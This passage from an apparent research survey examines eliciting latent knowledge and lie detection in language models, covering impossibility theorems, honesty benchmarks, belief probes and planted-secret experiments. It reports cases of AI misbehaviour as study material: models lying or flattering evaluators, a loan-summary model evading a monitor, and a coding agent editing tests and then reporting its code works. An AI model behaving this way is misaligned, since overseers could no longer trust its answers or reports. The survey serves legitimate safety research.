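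Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to ELK. The intended goal is to give the answer most likely to be true, and the wrong goal is to agree with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same answers are best for both goals there, but the best answers differ in any situation outside training where the evaluator would make a mistake. A training strategy that doesn't distinguish between agents that are optimal in training may therefore produce the simulator.

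The result is worse when the labels are imperfect. Suppose the engineer habitually approves one kind of bug, so 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. The simulator learns the habit and scores 1,000, while an honest model that always reports the truth scores 980. Theorem 5.1 covers "learnable" mistakes like these, where the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. If the evaluator makes such mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is a simulator, because the highest score goes to the answer the evaluator would give, and an agent with an accurate model of the world can tell when that differs from the truth.

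Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 20 snippets by accident, nobody can predict which ones, so the true answer is still the best guess for each verdict. Both models would score about 980 on average.

Economists have methods for getting people to reveal private information, but these don't help with ELK. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer actually hands over the object and takes the money. A solution to ELK has to produce an agent that answers honestly even when nobody will reward the answer or check it.

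### What the proof adds to the 2021 report

Christiano and colleagues had already described how the simulator ties with the honest reporter when labels are perfect and beats it when they are faulty. Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 make those arguments precise but don't seem to reveal a new obstacle.

The gain is mostly in knowing exactly when the argument applies. For example, it doesn't depend on the evaluator being human. The developers could replace the engineer with a team of experts and AI assistants, and Theorem 5.2 would still hold as long as the team's best guess is wrong in some situation outside training. So better labels, which the builder tried first in the 2021 game, can't provide certainty by themselves.

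The theorem doesn't cover the penalties that the builder tried next. Training that also penalizes complexity or computation time can favor one of two reporters with the same score. The breaker's stories about enormous predictors are still the only argument against those penalties, and the 2026 paper doesn't strengthen them.

In the paper's unusual sense of the word, a strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, the algorithm may output either one. This makes the last step in the proof of Theorem 5.2 very short, because developers who know nothing that rules out the simulator can't be certain of avoiding it. Most of the proof's substance is in showing that the simulator is one of the optimal agents.

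This also makes the abstract easy to misread. It states that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. Ordinary training scores only behaviour, but gradient descent favours some networks over others that score equally well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites several studies in which networks learned simpler functions first. Nobody knows whether this tendency favours honesty. If someone could show that it does, ordinary training would no longer be indifferent in the paper's sense, even with no change to the training itself.

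Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which removes ontology mismatch. This strengthens the negative result, since the simulator remains possible even when the AI thinks entirely in human concepts. But it also makes Theorem 4.1 less reassuring, because the real problem is harder than the one in the proof. A real model may have no variable that matches the question, and the paper leaves to future work what an honest answer would be in that case.

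### What more research could still achieve

The theorems give a funder who accepts them good reason to turn down a project that promises guaranteed honesty from better labels alone, but much less reason to turn down any other project.

Theorem 5.2 contains no probabilities, so it would be true whether training produced the simulator 999 times in 1,000 or once in 1,000. A developer choosing between two methods would want to know how often each one produces the simulator, and experiments might be able to estimate that.

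Theorem 5.1 does not rule out training an honest reporter, though it looks more damaging because predictable labeling mistakes give the simulator a strictly better training score. Christiano and colleagues point out that if training favored the honest reporter when all the labels were correct, it would still do so when a small enough share were wrong. In the code example, the preference for honesty would have to outweigh 20 labels. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable.

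Christiano and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the errors. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident it is clearly worse than some alternative. They could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, and drop the label if the person becomes unsure. Or they could look for the few examples that push the reporter hardest towards simulation, and label those again with more care. The researchers thought label errors were less likely to be a fundamental obstacle than the lack of any preference for honesty.

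Another possibility is to use feedback from a model's internals. The 2026 paper defines an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to each set of circumstances. Two networks that behave identically everywhere count as the same agent, whatever happens inside them, so the proofs don't cover a score that depends on internal activations. Friedl and colleagues themselves propose using interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, to provide feedback. There is some evidence that internals can help with elicitation. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a model to describe a secret word without ever stating it. They showed that they could recover the word, and compared methods that look inside the model with methods that use only its replies. But training a model to be honest is harder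 than recovering one word. A model trained against an internal signal could learn to produce the signal without being honest, so the same ambiguity would remain with a different evaluator.

Training a model to report what it knows can partly succeed even when the feedback rewards false answers. In one experiment from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for wrongly accepting one, with *s* varying between 0.5 and 1.5. Whenever *s* was above 1, accepting a wrong answer earned more than rejecting it. In each prompt, the researchers told the model how suggestible its evaluator was. At test time they described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a description the model had never seen in training. The rate of false agreement averaged 21.6%,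 compared with 47.9% for models trained on the same rewards without the descriptions. In six of nine runs the model learned to follow the descriptions, and in the other three it remained sycophantic.

This is consistent with Theorem 5.1, because the successful models still seem to be simulating their evaluator. They give true answers at test time because the evaluator in the prompt can't be flattered. But ELK would need a model to simulate an evaluator who knows things that no human does, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model could do this, because the researchers could do the sums themselves.

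### A small probability instead of a guarantee

There doesn't seem to be a published reply to the theorems yet. The closest thing to one is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which came out a month later. Francis Rhys Ward, a lead author of the impossibility paper, also co-wrote this one. It argues that a bad outcome is very unlikely, but doesn't try to rule it out.

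One proposal is to train a predictor on statements that distinguish facts from claims. If a guard says the vault is secure, the data records that the guard said so. Whether the vault is secure becomes a hidden variable that the system has to consider when it explains the guard's remark. A user can then ask whether people would say the diamond is safe, or whether it is safe. In ELK terms, answering the first question is human simulation and answering the second is direct translation.

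A network might still answer both questions in the same way. Bengio and colleagues assume that it won't, because a single fact can explain what many different sources say and is therefore a more compact explanation. They regard this as a premise that experiments would have to confirm. Their main theorem then limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

```
chance of a dangerous predictor  ≤  C × R
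```

Here *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that fraction by. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They argue, without measuring either number, that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is modest because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions.

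Bengio and colleagues concede that ELK is "not fully resolved", since a network may have beliefs that it can't put into statements. They argue that their safety guarantees don't need a full solution, because a predictor that used such beliefs to cause harm would have to make the coordinated errors that the theorem shows are unlikely.

The human simulator is an awkward case for this argument because its errors, though coordinated, all follow from the single rule of answering as people would. If a network can learn that rule easily, simulators may not be rare among predictors with low loss. The paper's appendix describes a similar possibility, in which the rarity of dangerous predictors can "collapse" if harmful errors happen to be of a kind that the loss barely penalises. Much of the original difficulty of ELK therefore remains in the sizes of *R* and *C*.

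Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to predictors of this kind, but the two papers don't conflict. Friedl and colleagues rule out certainty under indifference, while Bengio and colleagues offer a low probability under assumptions that might be false. Researchers can test some of those assumptions. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with similar loss and checking whether anything that affects training, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which ones are dangerous. If something does, *C* could be large and the bound may be of little use.

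## How can anyone check a method when a model's beliefs are unknown?

Friedl and colleagues can write an agent's beliefs into a diagram, but nobody can look up a trained network's beliefs. Researchers therefore have to test a lie detector, or a reporter for the vault, against inferred labels for those beliefs.

Labels for truth are much easier to get, but they don't show what a model believes. Suppose a language model tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The answer is false, and it could have come about in several ways:

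| Why the model answers "Sydney" | What it believes | Is it lying? |
|---|---|---|
| It learned the wrong fact | Sydney | No |
| Its prompt includes a convincing report that the government has moved | Sydney | No |
| It is writing lines for a character who is bad at geography | Canberra | Arguably not |
| Fine-tuning taught it to answer wrongly if the user's name is Alice | Hard to say | Hard to say |
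| It is trying to make the user lose a quiz | Canberra | Yes |

A fact-checker would mark all five answers wrong. A true answer can also be a lie if the model believes it is false. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests meant to measure honesty only check whether answers are true, so a model can score as more honest simply because it knows more.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind think the shortage of good labels is the main obstacle to research on detecting deception in AI. They study strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. ELK is a wider problem, because a human simulator doesn't have to be trying to fool anyone. But testing an ELK method also requires establishing what the model believed, which causes most of the difficulties Smith and colleagues describe.

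### Strategy or reflex

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals, and they think researchers should test detectors on its top level. At that level, the deceiver acts because of what somebody else will come to believe, as a poker player does when bluffing. Lower on the scale, a stick insect deceives birds without intending anything, and an opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may understand that its owner will draw the wrong conclusion, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door.

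It is hard to tell which level a model has reached. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which read the summaries and made the decisions. The synthetic data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to evade the monitor this way, or it may only have picked up a habit of being harsher about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow training environment.

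Finding out would take experiments like the ones people do on dogs. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the whining is probably a habit. Similarly, researchers could tell the model that no monitor will read the summary and see whether it starts to mention nationality. This only works if the model believes them.

A good detector can look bad if someone mistakes a model's habit for a plan to deceive. If nothing inside the loan model represents an intention to hide anything, the detector is right not to flag its summaries. But someone who has labelled those summaries as deceptive will count this as a miss.

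### Acting a part

Language models usually play a helpful and honest assistant, so researchers who want examples of deception often write scenarios that invite it. MASK contains 1,500 such scenarios, each of which pressures the model to say something false about a proposition whose truth is known. Ren and colleagues also ask the model about the same proposition three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they conflict, the model counts as having no belief, so its reply under pressure can't be a lie. Another language model works out what that reply asserted, and the reply is a lie if the assertion differs from the belief. By this measure, in early 2025 Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

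In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House. After an incident that nobody else knows about, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an agent who snaps to attention and gives the President his word that they are. MASK scores this as a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was under the White House. It put stage directions between the lines of dialogue, as if it were writing fiction, and writing a character who lies isn't the same as lying to the reader.

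They showed several Google models the system prompts from MASK, which are the instructions that set up each scenario, and asked whether each was a prompt the model would be likely to receive in deployment. The model had to explain its reasoning and then answer yes or no. They asked the same about prompts from PromptEvals, a collection from real users. Every model except Gemma, a smaller one, rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than the real prompts.

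That question might itself make a model suspicious, so Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the most likely job of the person who would write each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. They acknowledge, however, that a model that recognises a test when asked may not have done so while answering the prompt.

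Ren and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem. They left obvious role-play and placeholder names like "John Doe" out of their prompts, because these make a scenario look like a test. They also followed up GPT-4o's replies with a question meant to take it out of its role, and its account of whether it had lied agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This is decent evidence that the labels track something real. But a model that had only been playing a role would also agree afterward that what it said was false, so this check doesn't distinguish lying from acting.

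Some individual labels also look wrong because MASK checks only part of what the model said. In another scenario, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know about a rodent infestation, and they do. The model said yes, but made up reassuring details, such as that the rodents kept well away from the sanctuary. MASK labeled the reply honest because it checks only whether the staff knew. A language model that read the whole transcript labeled the reply deceptive. Smith and colleagues found many disagreements like this, and when they read the transcripts themselves, they often judged MASK's label wrong. They accept that such errors matter less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie.

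Errors in a test's labels can make a worse lie detector score higher than a better one. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked part of Liars' Bench, a collection of replies labelled as honest or lying. In that part, a model counts as lying if it answers a question about hazardous knowledge correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly when the user seems to mean harm. Another model disputed the official answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Cooney and colleagues aren't sure how much this affects results. If all the disputed "lies" were really honest, a perfect detector would flag only 66 of every 100 samples labelled as lies, and a detector that had learned the labelling errors would score higher.

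*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides some direct evidence about what happens inside a model that is playing a part. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical figures, including Darwin. They used a truth probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. They applied it to false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

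Prompting the model to play a character changed its answers but had little effect on the probe's readings. Fine-tuning it on 300 answers in character moved the probe's reading of the false statements only 0.05 towards true, and the model maintained those statements 14.2% of the time when challenged. More thorough character training moved the reading by 0.124, and the model maintained the statements 62.3% of the time. So a model can apparently assert a character's beliefs without adopting them, as Smith and colleagues suspected, and some training makes it adopt them in part. This conclusion depends on the probe, which Sturgeon and colleagues concede may be tracking something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

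### Prompts that change beliefs

MASK's labels assume that a belief the model reveals under neutral questioning persists under pressure. Smith and colleagues tested a similar assumption by giving Gemini system prompts that said it was Qwen, a Chinese model. A typical prompt said only that the model was a helpful assistant and gave its name and developer. Without such a prompt, Gemini says it is Gemini, so if it says it is Qwen when given one, the obvious label is "lie".

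The researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, asked it about itself, and counted the answers that mentioned Google. Gemini almost always identified itself correctly after a MASK scenario, but rarely did after a prompt saying that it was Qwen. Getting it to change its answer in the Qwen case took long interrogation with convincing evidence, or prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

A system prompt telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect, and neither did prompts that gave it a fictional or wildly implausible identity. This suggests that Gemini wasn't just obeying its system prompt. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain version changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its answer was honest. All four models they tested rated the Qwen prompts as far more plausible than MASK's. Perhaps a plausible prompt changes a model's beliefs, while an implausible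 one only leads it to role-play. The results with Darwin fit this idea, since a language model has good reason to doubt that it is Darwin.

Gemini may instead have learned to keep up an assigned identity without believing it, since companies often sell another developer's model under their own brand. An invitation to stop role-playing would then have no effect, because Gemini wouldn't be treating the identity as a role. The experiment is stronger evidence that the label "lie" is unreliable than that Gemini believed it was Qwen.

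### Other sources of labels

A researcher could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If a model writes that it is going to mislead the user, its intent is fairly clear. But a researcher who relies on this will label any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. A detector could then get a perfect score by responding to words about deceiving people, and the test wouldn't show whether it works when those words are absent. In 2025 Smith and colleagues thought that models still needed written reasoning for complicated deception, but expected that later models might plan silently or write their plans in a form that people can't read.

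Researchers can also train a belief into a model so that they know what it believes. Smith and colleagues were very optimistic about this approach until they realised that checking whether the training has worked requires the same methods as checking any other belief.

Training a belief into a model does seem to work sometimes. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned beliefs, such as that they were worthless, only while playing an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. In all 30 combinations of model and setting tested, the models still chose the trained belief more often than chance. In four of the sets of models, those trained to believe that they were worthless were also 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than those trained to believe that they were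 worthy. A trained belief can therefore survive a change of role and affect unrelated tasks. But the researchers had to test this setting by setting, so anyone who trains a belief into a model still has to check that the model holds it.

Studying models that act as well as talk gives better evidence of what they believe. If a coding agent edits a test so that it passes and then reports that the code works, its actions contradict its words. Smith and colleagues find this approach promising, though real behaviour is often harder to explain than behaviour in an experiment. For example, the agent may have learned to do this in training, without intending to deceive anyone.

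Research on human liars faces a similar choice. According to *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), lies in natural settings are more realistic, but researchers there often have to infer who was lying, and these inferred labels change the accuracy that studies report.

One could also hope that a detector trained on simple lies works on complicated ones. Smith and colleagues don't claim it will fail, but they object that nobody could show it had worked, and a developer will want evidence before pausing a deployment because a detector went off.

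Their appendix proposes a test that needs no labelled statements. Two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is giving useful information. In Werewolf, where some players have secret roles, a detector might merely learn to recognise the werewolf, since werewolves have the most reason to lie. Testing it on several related games would help rule that out. The researchers also found that models struggled to lie without a private scratchpad, and any detector would have to work better than reading the scratchpad.

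### Known falsehoods instead of deceit

The proposed substitute closest to ELK is detecting known falsehoods, where a model believes X and asserts not-X, regardless of intent. A perfect detector would come close to solving ELK for yes-or-no questions. The vault's owner could ask whether the diamond is safe, and if the model said yes and the detector went off, the owner would know that the model believed it was not.

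Smith and colleagues see two advantages in this. Known falsehoods are presumably much easier to produce than strategic deception, so researchers would have more examples to study. The detector also wouldn't have to catch the original deception, because after a test of dangerous abilities, a developer could ask the model whether it had held back and run the detector on its reply.

It also helps that nobody has to decide what the model wanted. Actions depend on beliefs and desires, so someone who knows two of the three can often guess the third. For example, someone who sees a dog creep towards unattended food can guess what it believes, because we know that dogs want food. Nobody is as sure what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything.

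The same uncertainty arises when someone has to infer a model's belief from its behavior. If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, that is evidence that it believes the answer only if it is trying to be correct. In a plain conversation the model only talks, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no other action to show which statement it believes.

A model trained to answer wrongly when it sees a trigger may know that its answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. With role-play, it isn't even clear what a perfect detector should do. Suppose a model is playing a spy, and the spy says something true. One could argue that the model is still asserting a falsehood, because it knows it isn't a spy, or that fiction can't be false.

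Many researchers still assume that beliefs stay the same from one prompt to another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) uses Liars' Bench to train probes that detect lies. A reply there counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. Cooney and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model lies only if it knows in that same conversation that its statement is false. This is the right definition for a detector that has to find some trace of the lie as the model tells it, but it is harder to verify.

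### What would count as a belief

In 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that a probe meant to detect a model's beliefs can easily detect something else. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" and none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann negated a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

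Negations are easy to add to the training data, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, worry more about other properties that coincide with truth. A sentence about a settled fact is usually true, easy to verify online, and believed by most Westerners. A probe could get the same score by detecting any of these properties. If it detected what most people believe, it would be a simple human simulator.

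They propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it gives compatible readings for a sentence and its negation, and the same reading when somebody rewords the sentence.
- **Uniformity:** one way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
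- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to write.

No single standard is enough to check a method. Accuracy can't be tested on disputed claims, such as string theory, though those are often the ones we would most like to ask about. Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers, and contrast-consistent search, an early method for finding beliefs, relied on it. But what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent, so a coherence test could mistake it for what the model believes. Some weak evidence also suggests that models don't represent truth in a uniform way, because researchers have found that truth can lie in different directions inside a model for positive and negative sentences about cities.

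Researchers can test use by altering the state and watching what the model does. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, they would make a model internally treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false and see whether it then recommends a newspaper for the rain. This test seems the most promising of the four for ELK, since some of a predictor's forecasts have to rely on where the diamond really is, regardless of what people think. But nobody understands the whole algorithm of a large model well enough to test use thoroughly.

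Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no states that meet these standards, in which case it wouldn't be very useful to say that they have beliefs. That would support the complaint that ELK is badly posed. More recent work makes this look less likely for capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three fields, which were kidney disease, games of Werewolf and experiments in social science. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions or bets. They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision on prompt *j*, their formula was

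```
logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)
```

Here *a<sub>j</sub>* = 1 means that the model chose "yes", and the logit of a probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The number α<sub>j</sub> measures how readily that prompt produces a "yes", and β<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly the decision depends on the belief. For the most capable models, the *z* inferred from one group of answers predicted the others well, typically putting 80–95% of comparisons in the right order. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference.

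Coherence is still only approximate. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact agreement with the laws of probability in models' internal representations, though one could say the same of people. A more serious limit for ELK is that a good human simulator's answers would also fit a single number, which is how strongly a person would believe the claim. Smolin and Wilder's result suggests that something like a belief underlies a capable model's answers, but it doesn't establish that this is the best information the model has.

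### How far ordinary facts go

The best reply to these doubts is that there is little doubt about many of a model's beliefs. If a model names Paris as the capital of France however the question is worded, and gives directions to Paris when a traveller asks the way to the capital, it knows the fact in any sense that matters here. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often. Researchers can therefore get models to lie about thousands of facts like the capital of France, and test detectors on the answers, without first settling what a belief is.

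Smith and colleagues largely accept this for neutral conversations, where they think consistent answers to reworded questions are often enough. Consistency is less reliable when the model has a reason to keep up a lie, because it may give the same false answer however the question is worded. Researchers then have to rely on the model's answers in another conversation. This is quite safe for a belief about the capital of France, since few prompts would change that belief. It is much less safe for beliefs about the model's own identity or situation, as the Qwen prompts showed, and these beliefs matter most in strategic deception.

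Models can also be wrong about themselves. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. It falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%, so this may partly be a weakness of older models. Even so, a model's confession is not a reliable label for what it was doing.

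The reply fails on the questions for which people most need ELK. If researchers ran MASK's procedure on the vault after a thief had swapped in a perfect photograph, a human simulator would answer every neutral question as if the diamond were safe, and MASK would record this as its belief. If it gave the same answer under pressure, *S* would equal *B* and the procedure would classify the model as honest. With the capital of France, researchers can at least tell that a model's neutral answer is correct and that the model had every chance to learn the fact, but they can't tell either for tampering that no person can detect.

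Cooney and colleagues describe a related circularity. To build a test, someone has to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some existing method can already expose. The team trained its test models to reveal a belief in their written reasoning while denying it in their answers. This design gives a fair test to detectors that read only the answers, but it favours detectors that read the reasoning and excludes beliefs that leave no readable trace.

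How much the lack of belief labels matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues describe a strong hope and a weak one. The strong hope is to support claims such as that there is at least a 95% chance that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider this well beyond current methods, and the missing labels are a large part of the reason. The weak hope is for a tool that helps auditors find bad behaviour, even if it detects something that accompanies lying rather than lying itself. Researchers can measure progress towards the weak hope without belief labels by giving the tool to some auditors and not others and comparing what each group finds.

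## Can models with known, planted knowledge supply the missing answers?

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models whose beliefs they have tried to plant. They train a model to hold some piece of information and misreport it, apply an elicitation method without giving it the answer, and count how often the method recovers the information. Smith and colleagues object that checking whether this training worked requires the same methods as checking any other belief. The objection is weaker for something like a secret word, because researchers can at least see whether the model uses the word in other tasks.

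Many of the quantitative results in empirical ELK now come from experiments on models with planted knowledge. Some are good evidence, but others look much weaker given the baselines the methods had to beat.

### Alice, Bob and a vault written in Python

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it contained Bob. When checking sums, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts an answer whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. They did this with eight base models and 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

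To elicit the model's knowledge, the researchers trained a probe on its activations for the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then tested the probe on the hardest quarter of Bob's. With Alice, the truth and the model's next answer are the same, so the probe could learn to detect either one, just as a reporter trained on easy questions could become a translator or a simulator. Testing on Bob's questions shows which one the probe has learned.

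The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random true item above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's mistakes got 0.53, and a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions got 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions got 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead.

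Contrast-consistent search, which relies on coherence and so needs almost no labels, did worse. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when trained on all the questions without labels, as its inventors intended.

A few months earlier, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, had built a version of the SmartVault as a Python list containing a diamond. In each short program, a "protector" and a "robber" act on the list. Three measurements then check how shiny and hard the contents are, and whether the printed description mentions a diamond. A robber can fool the hardness test by leaving a rock as hard as a diamond.

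The researchers don't plant knowledge in this model. They train it to predict the measurements and hope it also learns where the diamond is. A detection method gets 5,000 simple programs whose measurements are always right and 20,000 harder ones, a tenth of which make all three measurements wrongly indicate a diamond. Without labels identifying those programs, the method has to score real diamonds above fakes.

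Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault, although the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether they came close to the best possible score. Results on three other datasets were mixed. One of these uses stories in which an AI has to make a large profit but may deceive the auditors instead. Probes trained only on the simple stories scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate faked profits above real ones. The best technique on this dataset looked for signs that the measurements disagreed. That works if failed tampering resembles successful tampering, one of the assumptions ARC told contest entrants not to make.

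Both studies used questions whose answers people could check. Mallen and colleagues explain that this was their only practical option, because they would have had no way to grade answers to questions that human experts can't answer.

### Secrets that a model uses but won't state

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to keep planted secrets. They then asked a smaller model, the auditor, to guess each secret.

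| Model | What it knows | What the auditor knows at the start | What the auditor has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold", that it gives hints about | The model has a secret word | The word, in one guess |
| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish | The model follows an encoded instruction | The instruction, in five guesses |
| User gender | Whether its user is a man or a woman | The model knows the user's gender | The gender, in one guess |

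The secret word never appears in the Taboo model's training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. The gender model similarly learns the user's gender from advice that always suits that gender. All three models were also trained on attempts to make them reveal their secrets.

The researchers then checked that the models had learned their secrets. When asked to give hints about a word of its choice, a Taboo model consistently chose its secret word. All three models did about as well on such tasks as an ordinary model with the secret written in its prompt. This check is a version of the test of use that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed, and a decent reply to the worry that the training might have produced only a habit of denial.

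In each trial, the auditor saw one exchange with the secret-keeper and the elicitation method's output. In the baseline, it saw only the exchange. Black-box methods use a model's input and output text, while white-box methods also use its activations. One white-box method, the logit lens, shows which words would be most likely if the model's output were computed from a middle layer. Another uses sparse autoencoders, which break the activations into many features that people can try to name.

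The auditor faced two kinds of prompt. Some were ordinary requests, which the model answered using its secret. With these, the white-box methods improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. They gave almost no help when the researchers applied them to the original model, before it had a secret, which shows that the useful information came from the planted knowledge and not from the wording of the prompt.

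Other prompts asked for the secret directly. The best methods for these were black-box ones that had the model continue text that someone else had begun. Using them, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the side constraint and the user's gender, though random guessing would get the gender right half the time. White-box methods helped less. Almost no method worked on Taboo.

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to name its secret without representing it in its activations, which would leave white-box methods nothing to read. If so, direct questions are an unusually hard test for these methods. The predictor in the vault is an easier case, because it has to use its knowledge of the tampering whenever it forecasts the footage.

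It is less clear that anyone needed an elicitation method for these secrets. The experiment imitated people overseeing a more capable AI by using an auditor model with 4 or 8 billion parameters and giving it a single look. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a stronger model might have uncovered the secrets just by talking to the secret-keeper for longer.

### How planting leaves a trail

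Planted knowledge may also be easier to find than knowledge a model acquires in ordinary training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models trained for narrow purposes, including six Taboo models and 20 that had learned false facts. They ran each model, and the original model it was trained from, on the first few words of random web pages and subtracted one set of activations from the other.

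The web pages were unrelated to the training, but the difference still revealed the subject. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, it pointed to words about cooking. Adding the difference back at greater strength made the model write text like its training data. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good as investigators that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

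This could make a white-box method look good for the wrong reason. A detector might succeed because the model represents cakes all the time, and fail on a model that represents a fact only when it is relevant. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to training data on a single topic. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them, but it sometimes made the model learn the intended fact less well, and the researchers can't be sure that no other artefacts remain.

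Results on the Taboo model depended heavily on its training data. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, the first study of the model, found that both black-box and white-box methods recovered the word. In an early draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box methods also did very well on Taboo. They then retrained the Taboo and gender models with ten unrelated conversations for every relevant one, and reported that the earlier success had been unrealistic. On the retrained Taboo models, the best white-box method found the word about 4% of the time.

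The quirky model results are a milder warning of the same kind. Mallen and colleagues usually trained only a small set of added weights. When they retrained all of a model's weights instead, their best probe recovered 69% of the gap, down from 76%.

### A reporter for activations

The 4% figure comes from *Activation Oracles*, in which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on it. An Activation Oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. It is the closest thing in this literature to the reporter in the 2021 report.

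The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols, and the researchers add one of the other model's activations at each placeholder:

```
h'_i = h_i + ‖h_i‖ · v_i / ‖v_i‖
```

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the oracle's activation at placeholder *i*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is the activation from the model being examined. The formula rescales *v<sub>i</sub>* to the same length as *h<sub>i</sub>*, so that activations from different layers all have a magnitude the oracle can handle.

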